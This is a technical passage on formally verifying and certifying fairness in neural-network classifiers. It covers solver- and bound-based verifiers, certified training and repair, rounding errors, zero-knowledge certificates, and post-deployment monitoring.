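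The search also needs limits on each feature. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) takes these limits from the training data, which gives a range of 1 to 100 for weekly working hours in a census data set. A proof then covers combinations of feature values that no record contains, but not values outside the limits.

### How Fairify searches for a counterexample

Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases a solver may have to consider. Fairify reduces this number by dividing the inputs into boxes and simplifying the network separately for each box:

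1. **Partition the inputs.** Cut each feature's range into pieces no wider than a chosen size. Every combination of pieces is a box.
2. **Prune inactive neurons.** Use interval arithmetic to find units that can never switch on inside the box, and delete them. For the other units, a solver checks one layer at a time whether they could switch on.
3. **Call the solver.** Give a logic solver two copies of the smaller network and let it search the box for a counterexample.
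4. **Prune more aggressively if time runs out.** Run the network on 1,000 random inputs, delete units that never switched on and seem unlikely to, and call the solver again.
5. **Combine the answers.** A single counterexample refutes individual fairness for the whole network. Proving it requires a proof for every box.

In the one-feature network, the unit never switches on in the box of test scores from 0 to 0.2. Fairify can delete the unit in that box, which leaves the two copies with constant outputs of −0.4 and −0.6. Both outputs are refusals, so the box is fair. In the box from 0.4 to 0.6, the unit is always on, and the solver can return x = 0.45 as a counterexample.

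The pruning in step 2 is sound because a deleted unit would have output zero anyway. Step 4 is not sound for the original network, since a unit that stayed off for 1,000 inputs might switch on for another. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead, and measured no loss of accuracy from this pruning. But each box has its own pruned copy, so the company's software would have to choose the right copy for every applicant.

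### Fairify's results

Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. Most came from Kaggle, a website for sharing models and data, and the rest came from earlier research. The networks predict whether a bank's client will accept an offer, whether a borrower is a good credit risk, or whether a person earns more than $50,000. Fairify divided the inputs into 510 boxes for the bank data, 201 for the credit data and 16,000 for the census data.

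Fairify found counterexamples in 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes per network. A run of up to an hour with smaller boxes found them in three more. The other three remained undecided, and Fairify proved none of the 25 fair. Without pruning, the same solver settled only one network in 30 hours, and partitioning the inputs alone did not help.

The results for single boxes are more informative than the overall verdicts. One credit network had counterexamples in only two of its 201 boxes, and Fairify proved the other 199 fair. A larger census network was so difficult that Fairify attempted only eight of 16,000 boxes in half an hour and settled none. On another census network, the longer run settled 15 boxes, all fair. *Correct-By-Construction* mistakenly reports these 15 as violations.

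Some counterexamples describe unusual people. In one box from a test for racial bias, Fairify removed 86% of the network's neurons and found a violation in 21 seconds. The violation was a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week. One such pair refutes individual fairness, even if nobody like them ever applies.

Developers can also restrict the search to a target group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or doctorate. A fairness proof for that group may be useful even if the network is unfair to people outside it.

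### FairQuant: measuring how much of the domain is fair

Fairify gives the same verdict to a network with one counterexample and a network that discriminates everywhere. FairQuant distinguishes them by calculating the share of the input domain it can prove fair.

FairQuant uses bound propagation instead of a logic solver. For each box of inputs, it bounds the network's output twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. If both ranges lie on the same side of the acceptance threshold, everyone in the box gets the same decision regardless of the attribute, and the box is fair. If one range lies above the threshold and the other below it, changing the attribute changes the decision for everyone in the box, and the box is unfair. In all other cases, FairQuant splits the box in two along the feature that seems to affect the output most.

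Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, an applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, so a fair network must give the man and the woman the same decision in each of 30 pairs. FairQuant cannot prove this for the whole domain at once, so it splits the domain. After one split, it proves that the decisions match within all 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, which shows that 40% of the domain is fair. After another split, it proves the same for the six pairs with a score of 3, raising the share to 60%.

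This is a lower bound. Calculating the network's output for all 30 pairs shows that the man and woman get the same decision in 24 of them, or 80%. In the other six, the decision is to hire the woman and refuse the man.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven new ones that predict reoffending from COMPAS data. FairQuant finished analyzing each network in about eight minutes or less and found counterexamples in all 32. The table shows some of the results.

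| Network's data | Hidden neurons | Time | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 300 | 71 s | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Credit | 9 | 7 s | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Credit | 124 | 1 s | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Census | 128 | 4 min | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| COMPAS | 24 | 0.01 s | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| COMPAS | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

Networks with a zero under "proved unfair" can still have violations. After 15 cuts, FairQuant tests up to ten random people in each undecided box. If it finds a counterexample, it stops cutting and leaves the whole box undecided. The census network in the table has 71,012 known counterexamples, all inside undecided boxes.

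The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. FairQuant settled the entire domain for a COMPAS network with 10,000 hidden neurons but only 58% of it for a credit network with nine. The COMPAS data have six input features, compared with 20 for the credit data. The largest COMPAS network was also slightly less accurate than the smallest, so its decisions may have been no more complicated.

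When Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on the same 32 networks, it found counterexamples in 20 of them and proved almost nothing about most of the census networks. It ran out of memory on the two largest COMPAS networks, but the test computer had only 4 GB, an eighth of what Biswas and Rajan had used. Both methods need white-box access.

### A share of the domain is not a share of people

FairQuant's percentages weight every combination of features equally. In the hiring example, 80% of the domain is fair. But if 70% of applicants had an interview score of 1 and at most three years of experience, the decision would depend on sex for at least 70% of them. If no applicant scored 1, the decision might not depend on sex for anyone. The volumetric symmetric difference described earlier has the same limitation.

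An auditor with a population distribution can correct this. FairQuant works with boxes, so the auditor can replace each box's share of the domain with its probability:

share of people treated alike ≥ total probability of the boxes proved fair

Kim and colleagues note that their method extends easily to non-uniform distributions. The same boxes could also help assess demographic parity. In every box that FairQuant proves fair, the network either accepts everyone or refuses everyone, so the probabilities of these boxes under each group's distribution bound that group's acceptance rate. But if most of the probability lies in undecided boxes, the bounds will be too wide to be useful.

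### Proofs around single records

Some verifiers start from a person in a test sample and prove fairness only for that person and similar people. FairNNV, the part of NNV3 that checks individual but not yet group fairness, works this way. Tumlin and colleagues ran it on two small networks trained on the Adult Census data set, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and one with a single hidden layer of 50. They proved fairness for 87% to 89% of the records when only the sensitive attribute could change.

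This percentage also depends on the test sample. If it came from 100 random records, Hoeffding's inequality would give it a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points. If the sample contained no rural applicants, the percentage would provide no information about them, even though each proof was correct. FairQuant's percentage has no sampling error, but it gives inputs that describe common kinds of people the same weight as inputs that describe impossible ones.

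For a single record, an auditor can test the effect of a yes/no attribute without a verifier by running the model once with each value and comparing the outputs. This takes only black-box access. A proof becomes useful when other features can vary too, because there may be too many similar people to test. FairNNV verified 69% to 71% of the records when other features could vary by up to 0.05, but far fewer when they could vary by up to 0.10.

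### Training networks with guarantees

Verification identifies unfair networks but does not improve them. CertiFair (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) uses a verifier during training. It adds a penalty for unfairness to the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and the developer sets the weight of each. This encourages fairness across the whole input domain, but Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) note in *SMiLE* that the finished network has no guarantee for individual inputs.

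SMiLE changes the network's design to provide a fairness guarantee that needs no distribution. Two simple networks calculate a lower and an upper limit for the values that a larger network passes to its last layer, and SMiLE moves any value outside these limits to the nearest one. A solver can then ignore the larger network and check only the limits and the last layer. During training, the solver searches for pairs of inputs that might violate the fairness property, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to remove the violations. The guarantee applies once the solver proves that no such pair remains.

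This happened for every network that Francobaldi and colleagues trained on COMPAS, law-school and crime data, with race as the protected attribute. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more accurate than CertiFair's. In a separate test of robustness, SMiLE lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.6% to between 95.9% and 98.8%, depending on how strict the requirement was.

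SMiLE guarantees that changing a person's race changes the network's score by at most a chosen amount ε, but the decision may still change. If ε is 0.2, one person could score 0.1 and be accepted while an otherwise identical person of another race scored −0.1 and was refused. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same only for people whose scores are more than ε from the threshold. For the law-school networks, ε ranged from 1 to 5. On these networks' scale, a difference of 5 can separate an estimated probability of 8% from one of 92%.

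*Correct-By-Construction* aims to guarantee the decision itself. Training starts from a network that Fairify has proved fair. The proof is easy because the starting network has learned almost nothing, and Fairify verified one for each of six data sets in 2 to 38 minutes. During training, the algorithm randomly replaces some people's protected attributes with other values. It chooses the replacement probability so that, on average, the updates to the network's weights do not favour any group.

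The paper's central theorem shows only that a network is "expected to be" fair after an update, although the paper describes the resulting networks as provably fair. The argument covers the average update, which a real update can differ from, and relies on an approximation for small steps. Fairify verified only the starting networks. The trained networks were tested on samples, and changing the protected attribute never changed the decision for anyone in them.

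That is still better than the other training methods achieved. LCIFR, which certifies regions around single records, produced a law-school network that gave the same decision for both sexes on only 51% of test records. Certified training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across nine tests, from 80.8% to 80.2%. The largest loss was on COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

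### Repairing an existing network

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network that someone has already trained. Their tool, ProF, takes 100 training records and considers everyone who differs from one of them only in the protected attribute. It repairs the network in two stages:

1. Bound propagation calculates how far the values entering the last layer can vary among the people similar to each record. The algorithm adjusts the earlier layers to reduce this variation while trying to preserve accuracy.
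2. A solver finds the smallest change to the last layer that makes the network either accept or refuse everyone similar to each record.

If the second stage succeeds, the network is provably fair for the 100 records and the people similar to them. Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. On average, the original networks treated 9.2% of the chosen records unfairly, and the repaired networks treated none unfairly. The repair took about 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

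For everyone else, the improvement was measured, not proved. The share of decisions that depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.43% across the full data sets, and from 4.8% to 0.33% across 100,000 random inputs per test. Ma and colleagues report these as improvements of 95.93% and 93.16%, which are reductions in unfairness, not the shares of inputs treated fairly.

Even if a test on random inputs found no violations, some could still exist. With none in 100,000 inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would still be about 0.003%. The credit data set's domain contains more than 435 trillion combinations, so that rate would mean about 13 billion violations. Programs designed to search for discrimination found violations in many of the repaired networks, although on average they found only 5% to 16% as many as before the repair.

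The table compares the guarantees.

| Method | What it guarantees | Where | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiFair | Nothing for individual inputs | – | Less accurate than SMiLE |
| SMiLE | Score changes by at most ε | Whole input domain | Similar to ordinary training |
| *Correct-By-Construction* | Same decision, in expectation | Whole input domain | Average loss of 0.7 points |
| ProF | Same decision | Around 100 chosen records | Average loss of 2.3 points |

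### Models that never read the protected attribute

A network that does not receive the protected attribute automatically satisfies strict individual fairness, so no solver is needed to check it. The owner of an existing network can get this result by entering the same value of the attribute for everyone. A network that gives everyone the same answer also satisfies the definition.

A model can be individually fair and still accept groups at different rates because of proxies. If the owner of the one-feature network entered "group 0" for every applicant, the network would be individually fair. It would still fail the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.60, because test scores are lower in group 1.

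This objection also raises doubts about the value of training for strict individual fairness, since leaving out the attribute gives a stronger guarantee with almost no extra work. *Correct-By-Construction* does not compare its networks with ones trained without the attribute, so it does not show whether the more complicated method is more accurate.

Biswas and Rajan also test a broader definition, which requires the same decision for people who differ slightly in another feature. This avoids the trivial solution but creates another problem. Suppose a network must treat people alike if their weekly working hours differ by at most one, whatever their race. Someone who works 30 hours must then get the same decision as someone who works 31, who must get the same decision as someone who works 32, and so on. The network can satisfy this across the whole domain only by ignoring working hours. SMiLE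 avoids this problem by limiting how much the score can change, and ProF avoids it by proving fairness only around certain records.

A proof of strict individual fairness does rule out one form of unequal treatment. It guarantees that nobody within the feature limits would have received a different decision if only their recorded race or sex had been different. This is worth checking whenever a model takes the protected attribute as an input. All 25 networks in Fairify's benchmark did, and at least 22 of them violated the requirement.

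The proof also remains valid when the population changes. The lender in the urban and rural example could rely on it in both regions, provided it covered the features of applicants in each.

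## Checking what a fairness certificate covers

A fairness proof applies only to the network the verifier analyzed and, for group fairness, to the population distribution the verifier used. The table lists five checks for the recipient of a certificate, in the order to make them, with the matching entries from an invented certificate for a lender's credit model.

| Check | Entry in the certificate |
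|---|---|
| Property, groups and threshold | Demographic parity ratio of women to men is at least 0.8 |
| Exact model | Credit network, version 3 |
| Population distribution and date | Bayesian network fitted to the lender's applications from 2024 |
| Sound, or with an error probability | Sound (branch and bound) |
| Verifier's access | White-box |

### Reading the certificate line by line

The first entry covers women and men, but not race, age or combinations such as Black women. It gives no acceptance rates, so a reader cannot work out how much error in the population distribution the proof tolerates. Some certificates limit the difference between two acceptance rates instead of their ratio. A difference of at most θ guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only if the higher rate is at least 5θ. If θ is 0.05, for instance, the model must accept at least a quarter of the advantaged group.

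"Version 3" may refer only to the network's weights, but decisions also depend on the cut-off. Suppose the network gives scores between 0 and 1. Men's scores are spread evenly, while women's have a density of 2(1 − x), so low scores are more common among women. If the lender accepts everyone with a score of at least c, the acceptance rates are 1 − c for men and (1 − c)² for women, and the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1 − c. A cut-off of 0.15 gives a ratio of 0.85, which passes. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.25 to reduce its losses, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the model fails, although the network has not changed.

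Preprocessing, which turns an application into the numbers that a model uses, can have the same effect. Suppose a simpler model applies a cut-off of 0.15 to test scores after the software divides each score by the highest one in the data, normally 100. The cut-off is then a raw score of 15. If someone mistypes one score as 200, the cut-off rises to 30. With the same distributions as before, the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.70. A certificate should therefore identify the preprocessing code, weights and cut-off together. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files, can do this because it changes if they change.

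The third entry describes people who applied to this lender in 2024. The distribution may leave out people who never applied, and the applicant pool may have changed since then. The reader needs the distribution itself, not just its name, to compare it with a census.

A "sound" method cannot give a wrong result because of an unlucky sample. For a sampling method, this entry should give the error probability. A method may be called "sound" whether or not its proof allowed for rounding.

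White-box access lets the verifier analyze the weights, but it does not show that the lender uses those weights for real applicants. Black-box access has a similar problem, because the lender could use one model to answer the audit and another to assess applicants.

### Rounding errors

Most fairness proofs treat numbers as exact, but a deployed network rounds the results of its calculations. A common format, 32-bit floating point, keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.4 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

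A network can therefore be fair in exact arithmetic and unfair when it runs. Let x be a test score between 0 and 1 and s the protected attribute (0 or 1), and suppose the network accepts when

max(0, x + 16,777,216s) − 16,777,216s − 0.4 ≥ 0

In exact arithmetic, the large terms cancel, and the network accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.4. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the large number erases the scores of group 1. If the computer works from left to right, every member of group 1 gets −0.4 and is refused. If it subtracts 0.4 before subtracting the large number, every member gets 0 and is accepted.

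Boetius and colleagues' method does not handle floating-point errors, although they say it could be extended to do so. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters in both the verifier's calculations and the network's.

Murray demonstrated failures of the second kind for robustness, not fairness. He tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a formal proof of correctness. He found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only when the change to the image was about two millionths or less. For changes of the size researchers normally use, he found none among the test images.

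Murray then added a large constant inside each network and cancelled it later, much as in the example above. The altered digit classifier was still right on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. For the other two networks, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

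Murray's own certifier also calculates a limit on how far rounding can move the network's output for any input near the certified one. It rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false and still took only milliseconds per image. A computer has checked the proofs behind the method, but the separate program that applies it has no such proof.

A group-fairness verifier could use a similar limit. If rounding changes a score by at most η, only people whose exact score is within η of the cut-off can get a different decision, and the verifier can count them as undecided. In the earlier one-feature network, an η of one millionth leaves about a millionth of group 0 undecided, which is too few to affect the result unless the ratio is almost exactly 0.8. Rounding can more easily invalidate a proof of strict individual fairness, because a single pair of people can refute it.

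### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

A lender can use two cryptographic tools to prove statements about its model's weights while keeping them secret. The first is a commitment, a string computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them but prevents the lender from later claiming that it committed to different weights. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else.

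*FairProof* uses both tools to give each client a personal certificate. The certificate is a distance ε: anyone whose other features are within ε of the client's should get the same decision, whatever their protected attribute. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before deployment, the lender commits to the weights.
2. When a client applies, the lender fixes the protected attribute at one of its values and finds the polytope that contains the client's other features.
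3. It searches outwards through neighbouring polytopes, always crossing the nearest side first, until it reaches a side on the decision boundary.
4. It calculates a lower bound on the distance to that side.
5. It repeats the search for every value of the protected attribute and reports the smallest distance.
6. It proves in zero knowledge that the distance and the decision both follow from the committed weights.

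The lender proves that each new polytope in the search differs from the previous one in the on/off state of a single unit. The client learns how many sides the search crossed, but nothing else about the weights. The network's general design is public.

As described in the paper's main text, this procedure compares distances but not decisions. In the one-feature network, an applicant with a test score of 0.45 is 0.05 away from each group's cut-off, so the procedure would report a distance of 0.05. But this applicant's decision depends on their group, so no positive distance is correct. The lender should also prove that an applicant would get the same decision whatever the value of the protected attribute.

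Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than ordinary ones. The networks in *FairProof*'s experiments had at most ten hidden units. For a German credit data set, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and took up 43.5 kilobytes. The preparation covers every polytope, so the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of units.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids the polytopes by using CROWN. Its system, PANDA, runs CROWN outside the proof and proves only that the resulting bounds are valid. For image classifiers with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA produced a proof in about four to six minutes, and checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. On one of *FairProof*'s networks, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as *FairProof*, but *FairProof*'s proofs were smaller and quicker to check.

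These experiments tested robustness, which is only one part of a fairness certificate. They also used versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them would multiply the time by a small constant.

Rounding is a problem here too, because PANDA's proofs apply to calculations with rounded whole numbers, not to the floating-point network that the owner runs. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect but did not prove a limit on it. With 8-bit numbers on the *FairProof* network, PANDA's results differed from CROWN's by 12.6%. They report that another new system, Azkaban, accounts for this rounding, but its proofs are slower and much larger.

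Personal certificates provide no evidence before deployment. Like other proofs of individual fairness, they also do not show whether the lender accepts groups at similar rates.

### Certificates for a data set or for published averages

Zero-knowledge proofs of group fairness need information about a population, and some schemes take it from a data set. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) certifies decision trees. The model's owner proves, in less than two minutes, that it trained the tree with an algorithm designed to be fair. One motive for the method was that audits can be "highly sensitive to the test samples chosen", but the certificate depends on the owner's training records, which can also have coverage gaps.

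Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, certify any classifier that produces scores, in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The owner chooses a calibration data set and a cut-off for each group. It commits to them and to the model, and proves that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates on these records is below a public limit.
2. **Answering clients.** The client and the owner sign each application and decision, and the client sends a hash of them to the auditor.
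3. **Audit.** The owner proves that the gap was also below the limit among real clients. Random checks make it likely that the auditor will notice if many decisions came from a different model.

The second phase adds about 0.23 seconds per client. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the rest of the work averages about ten seconds per application. Because the cut-offs can differ between groups, a model with an OATH certificate can violate strict individual fairness.

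*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of the OATH paper, argues that certificates for a fixed data set cannot guarantee fairness when the population shifts. Auditing real applications solves part of this problem but still leaves out people who never apply. Franzese and colleagues assume that the owner does not invent clients, since fake applications could hide a disparity.

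Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, need no individual records. For a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a score between 0 and 1, they prove that

gap ≤ ¼ |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, δᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature, and Δᵢ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking δᵢ and Δᵢ from census statistics. They also derive a version for neural networks and prove a bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

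The bound can be loose. For a model with one feature of weight 2, where the group averages differ by 0.1 and everyone is within 0.5 of their group's average, it allows a gap of 0.55. The bound also applies only to the gap in average scores, not the gap in acceptance rates. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the gap in average scores would be 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 would accept all the men and none of the women.

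### Audit data that the owner already knows

A proof about a data set shows only how the model treats the records in it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to dishonest model owners, usually because an owner could know or choose the audit data in advance. Such an owner can prepare a model that treats those records fairly and other people unfairly.

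In experiments on three data sets, the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates was close to 0 on the audit records and close to 1 on new records from the same source. Standard statistical tests often failed to detect the manipulation. The cryptography was sound, and the proofs were correct for the audit records.

*Confidential-PROFITT* is vulnerable because it relies on the owner to commit to the real training data. OATH's first phase has the same weakness, but the audit of real clients is a second check. *FairProof* avoids the problem because it uses no reference data.

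Luck and colleagues propose that the owner first commit to the model, the auditor then draw fresh records, and the owner then prove the result. In their accuracy example, which uses 10,000 fresh records, a model whose error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor should not reuse the records, because the owner may have seen them.

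A certificate for a data set should therefore show that the commitment came first. An owner can also exploit a gap in a population distribution. If the distribution gives rural people zero probability, the owner can refuse all of them without affecting the certificate.

### Missing labels

A certificate of equal opportunity needs labels, which record who was actually qualified. Let q_g(x) be the probability that a member of group g with features x is qualified. The group's true positive rate is

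Σ p_g(x)q_g(x) over accepted x / Σ p_g(x)q_g(x) over all x

The population distribution gives p_g but not q_g. Suppose half of each group has a degree and a model accepts exactly those people, so the demographic parity ratio is 1. In both groups, 80% of people with degrees are qualified. Among people without degrees, 20% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified. The true positive rate is then 0.4/0.5 = 80% for group A and 0.4/0.7 = 57% for group B. Both groups have the same distribution of features and the same acceptance rate, so the feature distribution alone cannot reveal this difference.

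Labels are often missing for the people a model refuses. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. If it uses only known outcomes, every qualified person in its records received a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% for every group. Suppose the lender accepts half of a group and 80% of those borrowers repay. The group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 44%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. The lender could narrow this range by lending to a random selection of people whom the model would refuse, but it would have to accept the losses on those loans.

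Zhang and colleagues say their method extends to equal opportunity if one also conditions on the true label. The auditor would then need each group's averages among qualified people, which ordinary census tables do not provide.

### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring means recalculating the groups' rates from the deployed system's decisions. It can reveal problems that a proof about the original model does not cover, such as a change in the applicants, a preprocessing fault or a new cut-off.

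Small disparities take a long time to detect. Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applications from each group every week, and its acceptance rate for group B falls from 0.45 to 0.38 while the rate for group A stays at 0.50. Using VeriFair's intervals, which stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly, the lender would typically need about 54,000 decisions per group, or about a year of data, to show that the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is below 0.8. If group B's rate fell to 0.25, the lender would need only about 920 decisions per group, or less than a week of data.

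These figures assume the count starts when the change happens. If the lender averages over all past decisions, the earlier ones hide the change. After 54,000 decisions at a rate of 0.45, it would take another 135,000 at 0.38 to bring group B's overall rate down to 0.40, the lowest that passes. Using only recent decisions avoids this, but the intervals are wider because there are fewer records.

Monitoring equal opportunity takes longer still, because the lender has to wait to learn whether borrowers repay in full, which may take three years for a three-year loan.

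Monitoring the applicants' features can give an earlier warning. In the urban and rural example, a rise in group B's rural share to 20% would cause the fall to 0.38 that took a year to detect. The model passes the 80% rule only if that share is at most one in seven, and showing that the share exceeds this limit takes only about 1,900 applications from group B, or about two weeks. But the lender must know in advance that this feature matters, and roughly how often the model accepts rural people. An auditor with a suitable population distribution can calculate that rate before any rural people apply.
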